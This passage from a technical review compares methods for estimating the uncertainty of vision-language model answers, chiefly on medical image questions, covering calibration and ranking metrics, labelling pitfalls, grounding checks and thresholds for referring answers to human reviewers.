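- the anchor penalty, the squared distance between confidence and 0.5, which discourages extreme values;
- the alignment penalty, which makes changes in confidence follow changes in accuracy;
- a penalty for altering the probabilities of the answers themselves.

Suppose that replacing a scan with a black image lowers accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3 but confidence only from 0.9 to 0.8. The alignment penalty is the squared difference between the two drops, (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.09. Minimizing it teaches the model to lower its confidence when it loses evidence it needs.

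Senoglu and colleagues trained on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA and tested on that set and two others. The results for MedGemma (4 billion parameters) were:

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |

Training greatly improved the ranking on the familiar set, but much less on PMC-VQA. On MedXpertQA, which requires several steps of clinical reasoning, neither the trained method nor any of the others ranked answers much better than chance.

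The trained model's calibration error on the new tests was only slightly lower than a fixed confidence would achieve. Its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.155 across the three tests, compared with 0.280 for the best competing method, but assigning 50% confidence to every answer from the untrained model would have given 0.171. That fixed confidence would always give a Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, of 0.25. The trained model scored 0.243 on PMC-VQA and 0.257 on MedXpertQA.

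The anchor penalty may explain this. For MedGemma it had four times the weight of the Brier penalty, and with those two penalties alone, the model would report a confidence of only 0.6 on a question it always answers correctly. That would lower calibration error on hard tests and raise it on easy ones, which is what happened. A hospital that wanted reliable confidence percentages would therefore have to check the model on its own cases.

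Training can also make the answers less accurate. Without the fourth penalty, MedGemma's accuracy on PMC-VQA fell by 15 percentage points. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) warns that using reinforcement learning to train answers and stated confidence together may interfere with learning the answers and push confidence towards 0 or 1. It proposes leaving the trained model unchanged and estimating confidence from its internal states, which requires more access than asking the model how confident it is.

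### The spread of answer embeddings

The embeddings that Gautam and colleagues used to sort answers into groups can also show how far apart the answers are in meaning. This avoids having to decide whether "pouch" and "bag" mean the same thing. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance with a semantic volume. It samples several answers, takes each answer's embedding from the model's last layer and scales it to length 1. Two such embeddings are arrows from the same point that form two sides of a parallelogram. The parallelogram's area is near 0 when the arrows point in almost the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. With more answers, the area becomes a volume in more dimensions.

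Volume ignores how probable each answer was, so Lau and colleagues add what they call incoherence. For *k* sampled answers with probabilities $p_i$, the score is

$$V=\frac{1}{2k}\log\det\left(\Phi\Phi^{\top}+\epsilon I\right)+\frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

The rows of Φ are the embeddings, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when two answers are identical. The first term is the logarithm of the volume, adjusted for the number of answers. The second term is the average incoherence, which estimates the chance that two sampled answers differ. The weight α balances the two terms, and developers can choose it using questions without known answers.

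Here are three pairs of answers, with α set to 1 and ε ignored:

| Similarity of the embeddings | Probabilities | Volume term | Incoherence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 and 0.4 | −0.98 | 0.55 | −0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 and 0.1 | −0.98 | 0.90 | −0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 and 0.4 | −0.07 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The first pair could be "Paris" and "It's Paris". Incoherence counts them as different answers, but the small volume keeps the score low. In the second pair, the meanings are just as close, but the model spread most of its probability over other answers that the sample missed. In the third pair, the probabilities match those in the first, but the answers mean different things.

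On five sets of image questions with LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters), combining embedding spread with probabilities gave an average AUROC of 0.804. Semantic entropy scored 0.773, and Eigenscore, an earlier measure of embedding spread that leaves out the probabilities, scored 0.792. The gain in ranking over Eigenscore was therefore small. Calibration improved more, with an average ECE of 0.070 compared with 0.194 for semantic entropy. To get the ECE figures, Lau and colleagues rescaled each score to between 0 and 1 using a sample of questions without known answers. A sample with no very easy or very hard questions could distort that scale.

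The method works with few samples. On the everyday photographs of VQA v2, sampling two answers gave an AUROC of 0.85 and sampling five gave 0.87, while the best single-run score was 0.63. The method also needs no separate entailment model. After sampling, the calculation took less than a thousandth of a second per question, compared with about nine seconds for the slowest methods.

Closed models do not return embeddings, but a developer can pass their answers through a smaller open model and use its embeddings and probabilities. Lau and colleagues did this for GPT-4o with LLaVA and got better rankings than with GPT-4o's stated confidence. They recommend this method mainly for ranking, because a poor match between the two models can worsen calibration.

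As Lau and colleagues acknowledge, semantic volume still misses repeated errors, because both the volume and the incoherence are then low.

### Learned estimators

A small additional network can learn to predict uncertainty from the model's internal values, so the model doesn't have to answer the same question repeatedly. CoMet makes this prediction before the model answers. It distinguishes the number of answers the question allows from the number that remain plausible for the image. For example, "Is that a calico cat?" allows two answers and "What letter is on the bottle?" allows 26.

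In theory, CoMet considers *K* candidate answers and the probability $m_i$ that each is acceptable for the image. If $Z_1$ is the average of these probabilities and $Z_2$ the average of their squares, the uncertainty is

$$u=\log K+\left(2\log Z_1-\log Z_2\right)=\log\frac{\left(\sum_i m_i\right)^2}{\sum_i m_i^2}$$

The fraction on the right acts as a count of plausible answers. Suppose a question about a mug's colour has four candidate answers. If red has a probability of 0.95 and the others have 0.05 each, the count is 1.3. If the image shows a red mug and a blue mug, and those two colours have probabilities of 0.9 each and the others 0.05 each, the count is 2.2. If every candidate has a probability of 0.05, as might happen when the image is too dark to show any colour, the count is 4.

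In practice, the network learns to estimate the terms. Chun and colleagues collected 200,000 pairs of images and questions. For each pair, they took 32 candidate answers from similar questions in an existing dataset and had the vision-language model judge whether each answer was correct. This step doesn't require people to label the model's mistakes. They then adjusted part of the network using about 10,900 examples with known answers from two standard tests.

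The second step accounted for most of the improvement. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the average AUROC over eight tests was 0.592 without it and 0.798 with it. When the extra examples came only from the original training collection, the average was 0.685, about the same as VL-Uncertainty's 0.678. Some of the improvement carried over to tests that supplied no examples, such as VizWiz, where AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.783.

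A network trained directly on the same labelled examples, without the separation into two terms, reached 0.775, so the separation adds about 0.02. Much of CoMet's lead over the untrained scores may therefore come from the labelled data. CoMet doesn't take the answer as input, so it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question about the same image.

*FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does take the answer into account. It feeds a small network with token probabilities, entropies and internal representations of the image and text, all from the run that produced the answer, and the network estimates the probability that the answer is a hallucination. A larger vision-language model labels the training examples by comparing each answer with a reference answer and the image. A developer therefore needs questions with known answers, and any mistakes the larger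 model makes end up in the labels.

Tong and colleagues trained FaithSCAN on 2,000 questions from each dataset. With InstructBLIP and an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA model, it had the highest AUROC on one of three test sets, HalLoc-VQA (0.754 and 0.779, respectively). Another method did slightly better on each of the other two. On HaloQuest, which includes questions with false premises, simple logistic regression trained on the same data reached 0.735 and 0.834, while FaithSCAN reached 0.713 and 0.827. The test and training questions came from the same datasets, so the results are little guide to how well these methods would work on a new kind of image. FaithSCAN also depends on the internal design of one model, so a developer who replaces that model must retrain FaithSCAN.

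### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write a chain of reasoning before the answer, which changes what the answer's probabilities mean. Once the chain contains "there is a chair beside the table", the word "yes" is almost certain to follow, even if there is no chair. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually improves accuracy but tends to make scores based on the answer's token probabilities worse at ranking answers.

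Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, tested this on 1,000 yes-or-no questions from POPE about whether an object was in a photograph. Four models answered the same questions, always choosing the most likely token. Singal computed the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each step, then averaged it over the answer and, separately, over the reasoning. The AUROC values show how well each average separates wrong "yes" answers from right ones:

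| Model | Questions with reasoning | Answer entropy | Reasoning entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0.899 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 100% | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 99% | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| InternVL3-8B | 50% | 0.675 | 0.608 |

InternVL3's two figures cover different questions. Where it wrote out its reasoning, answer entropy scored 0.602, so the two measures were about equal.

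For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, low answer entropy gave no useful information on these questions. Reasoning may not be the only cause, since this version gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions. If its answer entropy would have been high on those questions, leaving them out would weaken the score. The figures are also based on only 34 to 51 wrong "yes" answers per model.

Answer entropy was still informative in other cases, reaching 0.716 on GLM and 0.662 for the Qwen reasoning model on the harder questions of HallusionBench. In a small trial on VQA v2, it reached 0.668 for yes-or-no questions but only 0.467 for free-form answers, where reasoning entropy reached 0.733. A developer therefore can't assume that low answer entropy means a reliable answer from a reasoning model, and should test reasoning entropy as well.

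Reasoning entropy also misses confident errors. For 11 of the 34 wrong "yes" answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the entropy was below the median for correct ones. Singal did not test sampling several complete reasoning chains, which could expose some of these errors if the chains led to different answers.

For simple questions, a model that answers directly may be the better choice. When Singal kept about 63% of the POPE questions, the direct Qwen model got 96.7% right with questions filtered by answer entropy. The reasoning version got 93.8% right with questions filtered by whether it gave a clear answer and how long its reasoning was.

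### Access, cost and weaknesses

A pass here means one run of the vision-language model:

| Signal | Access needed | Passes needed | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average or maximum NLL | Token probabilities | 1 | Changes with length and wording |
| Probability of the option label | Token probabilities | 1 | Works only for multiple choice |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 1, or 2 if asked separately | Usually too high |
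| Semantic volume | Embeddings and probabilities, possibly from a substitute model | 2 or more, plus the main answer | Low when the model repeats an error |
| CoMet | Internal values | 1, before answering | Needs labelled data similar to the task |
| FaithSCAN | Internal values | 1 | Needs new training for each model |
| Reasoning entropy | Token probabilities of the reasoning | 1 | Misses errors that follow confident reasoning |

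## Checking the scores against correct answers

How much these weaknesses matter depends on the model and the images, so a developer has to check the scores against answers known to be right or wrong. *Position* (2026), a critique of uncertainty methods for text models, points out that there is no correct uncertainty value to compare a score with. A test photograph may be labeled with the correct name of the object, but not with how uncertain the model should be. Evaluators therefore check whether the score is high on wrong answers and low on right ones, and every result depends on how they decide which answers are right.

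### Deciding which answers are right

The simplest rule, exact match, accepts an answer only if its text is identical to a reference answer. This works for multiple-choice letters but rejects many correct open-ended answers. For example, if the reference is "right frontal lobe", exact match marks "The lesion is in the right frontal lobe" as wrong.

Word-overlap measures allow for such differences but can make worse mistakes. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and combines the share of the answer's words in that series with the share of the reference's words. The correct sentence above scores only 0.55 against the reference because five of its eight words are extra. The answer "left frontal lobe" names the wrong side of the brain but scores 0.67, so any cut-off that accepts the correct sentence also accepts this wrong answer.

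*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven rules for labelling answers correct or incorrect with the judgements of four people on each of 450 text answers. Language models used as judges agreed best with people. Most of the word-overlap and embedding rules agreed poorly, and small changes to their cut-offs made a large difference.

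They also found that answer length can make an uncertainty score appear to detect errors. Word overlap tends to penalise long answers, and so do some uncertainty scores based on token probabilities, so the score and the labels can agree only because both depend on length. Under several of the overlap and embedding rules, answer length alone was competitive with uncertainty methods, but it ranked last when a model labelled the answers.

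A model judge works best with a narrow task. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), the judge receives the question, the answer and the reference, and decides only whether the answer matches the reference. The paper also uses different judges for the training and test questions, so a method that learned the first judge's mistakes gains nothing from them in the test. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model for both the uncertainty score and the labels, as RadFlag did with GPT-4. With image questions, a judge that reads only text also can't check whether "pouch" is a fair name for the bag in a particular photograph.

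Human graders remain the standard, but they disagree too. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had two people label the same model's answers to text questions. The labelers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.88 on ordinary trivia and 0.75 on ambiguous questions.

Two of three radiologists might accept the answer "pneumonia" while the third thinks the shadow is fluid. A majority vote would count the answer as correct and leave no record of the disagreement. A high uncertainty score would then count as a false alarm, even though it is reasonable for a scan that divides radiologists. Dropping the question gives cleaner results but makes the test easier than the real task, because the deployed system will still receive scans like this one. Recording the answer as two-thirds correct works for measures that compare confidence with a number,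 but not for AUROC, which needs each answer labeled either correct or incorrect. It seems best to report results both with and without the disputed questions.

### Three measures on 100 answers

Suppose a model has answered 100 questions, and a careful grader has labelled each answer. Confidence in an answer is its agreement, the share of sampled answers with the same meaning.

| Agreement | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
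|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 14 | 11 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 27% |

AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one. With $N_w$ wrong answers, $N_r$ right answers and uncertainty scores *u*,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{N_wN_r}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{right}}\Big(\mathbf 1[u_i>u_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[u_i=u_j]\Big)$$

where each bracket counts 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The 40 wrong and 60 right answers make 2,400 pairs. Each of the 11 wrong answers with an agreement of 0.5 is more uncertain than 56 right answers and ties with 4, which gives 58 points, or 638 for all 11. The 11 wrong answers at 0.8 earn 49 points each, or 539. The 18 unanimous errors earn only half a point for each of their 42 ties, or 378 in all. The total is 1,555, so the AUROC is 1,555/2,400, or about 0.65.

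The expected calibration error divides the answers into *M* groups by confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{N_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $N_m$ is the number of answers in group *m*, *N* is the total, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. The gaps are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.23, and weighting them by group size gives 0.275. One group can have a large gap even when the average is small, so Chen and colleagues also reported the largest gap. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA on MMBench, it was 0.246, more than three times the model's ECE of 0.075.

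The Brier score needs no groups:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer *i* and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each unanimous error adds a full point, so those 18 answers account for 18 of the 29.35 points in the sum. Dividing by 100 gives 0.29. A model that claimed 60% confidence in every answer would do better, with a score of 0.24.

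An obvious fix is to replace each confidence with the accuracy of its group, so that 1.0 becomes 0.70, 0.8 becomes 0.56 and 0.5 becomes 0.27. This lowers the ECE on these answers to zero and the Brier score to 0.22. The AUROC stays at 0.65 because the order of the groups hasn't changed. A user now sees 70% on all 60 unanimous answers, which matches their accuracy, but the system still can't distinguish the 18 wrong answers from the 42 right ones.

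The results are also imprecise because the test has only 100 answers. By a standard approximation, the margin of error on this AUROC is about ±0.11, so another score with an AUROC of 0.70 might not be better. The smallest group's accuracy of 27% is based on 15 answers and could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

### How wrong labels change the results

Replacing the careful grader could change which answers are marked correct, even if the model's answers and scores stay the same. Exact-match grading might reject ten of the unanimous right answers because of their wording, and a lenient model judge might accept ten of the unanimous errors because it makes the same mistakes as the first model.

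| Labels | Right answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful grader | 60 | 0.65 | 0.275 | 0.29 |
| Exact match, rejects 10 right answers | 50 | 0.56 | 0.375 | 0.39 |
| Lenient judge, accepts 10 wrong answers | 70 | 0.76 | 0.175 | 0.19 |

The lenient judge is the more dangerous of the two because it makes the score look good by marking confident errors as correct, and those are the errors a safety check most needs to find.

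Purely random errors are easier to reason about. If every label has the same probability *p* of being flipped, then, as Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=\mathrm{AUROC}\,(1-2p)+p$$

Flipping 10% of the labels lowers an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.82 and one of 0.60 to 0.58. The better method still scores higher, but its score falls more. These figures are exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common. If 90% of the answers are right, flipping 10% of the labels lowers an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.70, because half of the answers labelled as wrong are actually right. Careful labelling therefore matters most for accurate models, which are also the ones a hospital is most likely to consider.

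Real labelling errors are rarely random. Ilia and Aziz measured their effect with four small text models, seven uncertainty scores and about 100 hand-labelled answers for each model and test. On one trivia test with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the best score under human labels was based on how rarely the samples contradict the answer, with an AUROC of 0.82. Plain entropy was the worst, at 0.67. Under the least accurate automatic labels, the contradiction-based score fell to 0.71 on average and entropy rose to 0.96, so a developer who relied on those labels would have chosen the worst of the seven scores. Accurate automatic judges also distorted the results. The AUROC of Llama 8B's stated confidence was 0.92 with human labels but averaged 0.81 with the better automatic ones.

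Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used automatic labels, only 14 compared them with human judgements. Automatic labels also make it easy to favour a method, on purpose or not. When Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the most favourable labelling rule for each method, the share of tests where perplexity (a simple token-probability score) ranked in the top three rose from about 13% to 44%.

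They recommend computing the AUROC separately with the labels of several judges and averaging the results. With one judge, the random variation could reach a standard deviation of 0.04, and using four roughly halved it. Averaging doesn't help with mistakes that all the judges share, so someone also has to label a sample by hand. Ilia and Aziz found that even a small sample could separate good judges from bad ones. They advise comparing the AUROC under the judge's labels with the AUROC under the human labels, since two judges that agree with people equally often can still rank the uncertainty scores differently.

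### Turning a score into a probability

ECE and the Brier score compare confidence with accuracy, so they need a confidence value between 0 and 1, which entropy doesn't provide. If ten sampled answers split evenly between two options, their entropy is 0.69 in natural logarithms, but that doesn't mean a 69% chance of error. Entropy can also exceed 1, reaching 2.30 when all ten answers differ.

Min-max scaling stretches or shrinks the scores to fit the range:

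$$c=1-\frac{u-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}$$

When uncertainty ranges from 0 to 2.30, a five–five split between two answers gets a confidence of 0.70, although each answer appears in only half the samples. On a yes-or-no question, the maximum uncertainty is 0.69, so the same split gets a confidence of 0. Neither confidence value is based on how often such answers are correct.

Fazla, Testoni and colleagues used this scaling for all their scores in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026). They set the minimum at 0 and the maximum at the 99th percentile of scores on 1,000 separate questions, so that a few extreme scores would not compress the rest into a narrow range. This treats every method alike, but it can distort a score that already has a natural conversion to a confidence. For example, an option label with a probability of 0.62 has a negative log-likelihood of 0.48.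 If the maximum were 4, scaling would turn that into a confidence of 0.88 instead of 0.62.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for the options by a temperature *T*. Random sampling does the same, but here the developer does it afterwards and chooses *T* so that the probabilities fit a set of labelled answers. If a model gives four options 95%, 3%, 1% and 1%, a *T* of 2 lowers the first to 72%, but it still ranks first. Chen and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of image models on MMBench, especially where calibration had been poor.

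Temperature scaling can slightly change how questions rank by confidence, so the AUROC may change too. For example, a model might give its top option 62% on one question, with about 13% on each of the other three, and split 60/40 between two options on another question. At a temperature *T* of 2, the top probabilities fall to 42% and 55%, so the second question now ranks as the more confident one.

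If a score isn't based on option probabilities, a developer can convert it to a confidence by fitting a curve to labelled answers. Ilia and Aziz used logistic regression, which finds the S-shaped curve that best predicts correctness from the score. A cruder method is to replace each confidence with its group's accuracy, as in the example of 100 answers. With either method, the developer should fit the conversion on one set of questions and measure the ECE on another, because the conversion can fit chance patterns in the first set.

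A conversion also carries over only if a given score corresponds to the same rate of correct answers on the new questions. In the example, unanimous answers were right 70% of the time. If a new version of the model is right in 85% of its unanimous answers, the old conversion will be too cautious. If the hospital starts using the model on a type of image for which unanimous answers are right 35% of the time, the screen will still show 70%. The scores alone may not reveal such changes, so each new model and each new type of image needs its own labelled sample.

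### Eight scores on medical images

Fazla and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons so far. They took 1,680 multiple-choice questions from GMAI-MMBench, a collection of medical image tests, with 210 for each of eight image types. Twelve vision-language models answered each question ten times at temperature 0.6, and did so again with the options in up to four different orders, in case a model favoured a particular letter. The researchers counted the majority answer as the model's choice.

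Three of the eight uncertainty scores were the average, maximum and label versions of the negative log-likelihood. Two measured disagreement (sample consistency and semantic entropy), two measured the spread of answer embeddings, and one was the entropy of the sampled answers' probabilities. The table shows seven of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, label likelihood | AUROC, best other score | ECE, label likelihood | Lowest ECE of any score |
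|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 0.720 | 0.675 | 0.205 | 0.197 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 0.642 | 0.633 | 0.398 | 0.394 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4% | 0.656 | 0.657 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 0.551 | 0.562 | 0.531 | 0.187 |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 0.578 | 0.539 | 0.559 | 0.439 |
| Molmo-72B | 35.2% | 0.598 | 0.558 | 0.346 | 0.108 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.333 | 0.150 |

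Label likelihood was among the best methods at ranking on 11 of the 12 models, allowing for chance. On Molmo-7B, it did no better than guessing. Fazla and colleagues state that they used the ten-answer setting for every method, so a developer who plans to compute label likelihood from a single run should test it under that condition.

Scores that ranked answers well were often badly calibrated. On the two MedGemma models, which Google built for medicine, the ECE of label likelihood was above 0.5. Part of that error may come from the min-max scaling rather than the models. GPT-4.1-Mini's ECE was above 0.39 with every score. Fazla and colleagues suspect that its later training made it overconfident however confidence is measured. A hospital therefore shouldn't display converted scores as percentages.

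A low ECE can also mislead. Molmo-72B's lowest ECE, 0.108, came from a measure of embedding spread with an AUROC of only 0.550, so most of the converted scores may lie near the model's accuracy.

The type of image affected the results more than the choice of score. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ranking and calibration were both best on MRI scans, where the model's accuracy was 69.3%. They were worst on histopathology slides (32.3% accuracy) and endoscopy images (34.2%). There, the ECE was around 0.40 and every AUROC was below or close to 0.60. Fazla and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores are least informative where the model performs poorly, which is where a hospital would need them most.

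Part of this pattern may come from the multiple-choice format. Suppose every question has four options and a model either can work out the answer or guesses at random. A model with 32.3% accuracy would then work out about 10% of the answers and guess the rest, so most of its right answers would be lucky. Even an uncertainty score that was high on every guess and low on every other answer would have an AUROC of only 0.65, because it couldn't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. At 69.3% accuracy, the same score would reach 0.93. These figures are rough, since real models often have partial knowledge and these questions had between two and five options. With open questions, lucky guesses are rare, so the link between accuracy and AUROC might be weaker.

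Even here, the link doesn't hold for every model and score. Fazla and colleagues calculated the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the eight image types for each model-score pair. It was at least 0.5 in 74 of the 96 pairs, but close to zero (0.06) for semantic entropy on MedGemma-4B and −0.50 for label likelihood on Molmo-7B. The negative correlation means that the score tended to rank answers better on image types where the model was less accurate. Each correlation uses only eight points, so one unusual image type can change it greatly. The link between accuracy and calibration was weaker.

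A developer should therefore measure the AUROC separately for each type of image. A pooled AUROC can look good just because the model is less certain, and more often wrong, on slides than on MRI scans. That difference helps when sorting a mixed set of images, but not when a pathologist sends the model only slides.

Fazla and colleagues chose multiple choice because it gives clear labels, but some replies were still hard to label. When a reply didn't follow the required format, another model worked out which option it meant, and a check of 130 cases found it 95% accurate. About 8% of the replies from Qwen2.5-VL-72B matched no option at all. Across the models, some of the failed replies were gibberish and others were refusals. A manual check traced failures to options that didn't fit the question, images that didn't match it, or images too poor to use. Refusing in such cases is the right response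 for safety, but the format has no label for it. The standard questions also always include the right answer, while a doctor with a real patient has no list of options to start from. The same group ran a separate test with the right option removed. No clinician checked that every question in the sample was meaningful.

### Checking the answer against the image with a second model

A conversion can't separate confident errors from confident right answers, so separating them requires new evidence. In *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding*, Padhi, Kaur and colleagues (2025) get that evidence from a second model that compares the answer with the image, a step known as grounding. They had checked 75 cases by hand from Slake, a set of medical image questions, and found that LLaVA-Med gave the same wrong answer every time in 25 of them. In one of these cases,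 it named the lung and spinal cord in an MRI scan of the brain. A model that outlines organs detected no lung there and returned a confidence of zero.

Their method has three steps:

1. Sample 20 answers and compute a confidence from their agreement.
2. Have the second model rate how well each answer fits the image, and average the ratings.
3. Combine the two as

$$\mathrm{Conf}=\mathrm{Conf}_{\text{agreement}}\times\mathrm{Conf}_{\text{image}}^{\,1/T}+C$$

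Padhi and colleagues chose *T* and *C* with 20% of the questions and tested on the rest. They tried several second models. CLIP measures the similarity between a text and an image, and BiomedCLIP is its medical version. Llama 3.2 Vision and two versions of Qwen2-VL, one of them medical, were asked to reply "yes", "no" or "not sure". These are the ECE values for two of the four agreement scores, with LLaVA answering the everyday questions of VQA v2 and LLaVA-Med answering Slake:

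| Test and agreement score | Original | Temperature scaling only | With CLIP or BiomedCLIP | With Llama 3.2 Vision | With Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2, word overlap | 0.169 | 0.081 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| VQA v2, semantic entropy | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.073 |
| Slake, word overlap | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Slake, semantic entropy | 0.376 | 0.222 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.247 |

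Most of the values fell sharply, but both Slake results were worse with the medical Qwen model than with temperature scaling alone. An ECE of 0.004 seems suspiciously low, and the fitted settings may explain it. With BiomedCLIP, *T* was 0.1 and *C* was 0.2, so the formula raises the image rating to the tenth power. A rating of 0.7 becomes 0.03, and a rating of 0.3 becomes almost zero. Even with perfect agreement, the final confidence would be 0.23 for the higher rating and 0.20 for the lower one. Unless BiomedCLIP often gave ratings well above 0.8, nearly every answer must have had a confidence of about 20%.

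LLaVA-Med got most of the Slake questions wrong, so giving every answer the same low confidence would be well calibrated but wouldn't help identify the right answers. All four agreement scores also had nearly the same ECE under BiomedCLIP, between 0.004 and 0.008, which would be expected if the formula had erased the differences between them. Padhi and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

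On VQA v2, *C* was usually 0.5, so an answer that the second model rejects completely still has a confidence of 50%. An answer with full agreement and a full image rating would get 1.5, which isn't a probability unless the program caps it at 1. The instructions to Llama and Qwen include the answer but not the question, so a second model can check "a red fire engine" against a photograph, but not a bare "yes" or "two".

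A second model is much less useful as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the example, 42 of the 60 unanimous answers are right, or 70%. Suppose a second model accepts 38 of the right answers and only 4 of the 18 errors. About 90% of the accepted answers are then right, and the method has caught most of the confident errors. If the second model instead tends to make errors on the same pictures and accepts 14 of the 18, only 73% of the accepted answers are right. The check has then barely improved accuracy, and the errors it accepted appear to have been confirmed.

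The first and second models could plausibly make the same mistakes. LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which is also one of the second models, so a detail the encoder loses could mislead both. A photograph of a bag that looks like a pouch might also fool models with nothing in common. Before relying on such a check, a developer can collect the first model's unanimous errors from a labelled set and count how many the second model accepts.

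## Setting a threshold for refusing or referring a question

An uncertainty score prevents harm only once someone decides how high it must be for the system to refuse a question or refer it to a person. A lower threshold stops more wrong answers but also withholds more right ones, so the choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### Coverage and the errors that get through

Under selective answering, the system answers when the uncertainty score is at or below a threshold τ, and otherwise refuses or refers. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a paper on clinical language models, describes this as trading coverage for a lower risk of error. For *N* questions with uncertainty scores $u_i$, the two quantities are

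$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[u_i\le\tau],\qquad \mathrm{error}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf 1[u_i\le\tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[u_i\le\tau]}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if answer *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right. The 100 answers from the earlier example, which had three levels of agreement between samples, allow three thresholds:

| Answers released | Coverage | Errors released | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
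|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 40 | 40% | 0 |
| Agreement of 0.8 or more | 85% | 29 | 34% | 4 |
| Unanimous only | 60% | 18 | 30% | 18 |

The first step is worthwhile because it stops 11 errors and withholds only 4 right answers. The second stops another 11 errors but withholds 14 right answers. After that, the score can't separate the remaining answers, because they are all unanimous and therefore tied. No threshold on this score can bring the error rate below 30% unless the system stops answering altogether.

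A model's accuracy does little to predict these figures. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* cites an evaluation in which medical language models that diagnosed well did not necessarily abstain appropriately.

### Weighing an error against a review

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being wrong. Releasing it costs *p* times the cost of an error on average, and referring it costs one review. The system should therefore refer when

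$$p\times C_{\text{error}}>C_{\text{review}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

If an error is 20 times as bad as a review, the threshold for referring an answer is a 1/20, or 5%, chance of being wrong. Releasing an answer with an 8% chance of being wrong is, on average, 1.6 times as bad as a review, so the system should refer it. At 3%, releasing the answer is only 0.6 times as bad, so the system should release it.

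The rule requires a calibrated probability. If a model assigns 97% confidence to answers that are right only 80% of the time, the rule releases them all, with an average loss per answer equivalent to four reviews. A developer who has only entropy or another raw score must first use labelled answers to convert it to a probability.

The 5% threshold also applies to each answer, not to the average across released answers. Suppose a system releases 80 answers with a 2% chance of error and 20 with a 12% chance. The average is 4%, which is below the threshold, but it is still better to refer the 20 riskier answers. Referring them takes 20 reviews. Releasing them would produce 2.4 errors on average, which is as bad as 48 reviews if each error is as bad as 20.

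For the 100 answers in the table, the rule refers every question. Even the 60 unanimous answers are wrong 30% of the time, so releasing them would be as bad as having to do 360 reviews. Releasing them makes sense only if an error is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a review.

So far the rule assumes the reviewer is always right. If reviewers are wrong with probability *q*, and their errors cost the same as the model's, the threshold rises to $C_{\text{review}}/C_{\text{error}}+q$. A reviewer who errs on 3% of cases raises it from 5% to 8%. The threshold can also vary within a single hospital, because some errors cost more than others. If missing a collapsed lung costs 200 times as much as a review, the threshold for that finding is 0.5%, while 5% might be reasonable for a broken toe.

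### Filtering answers about radiology images

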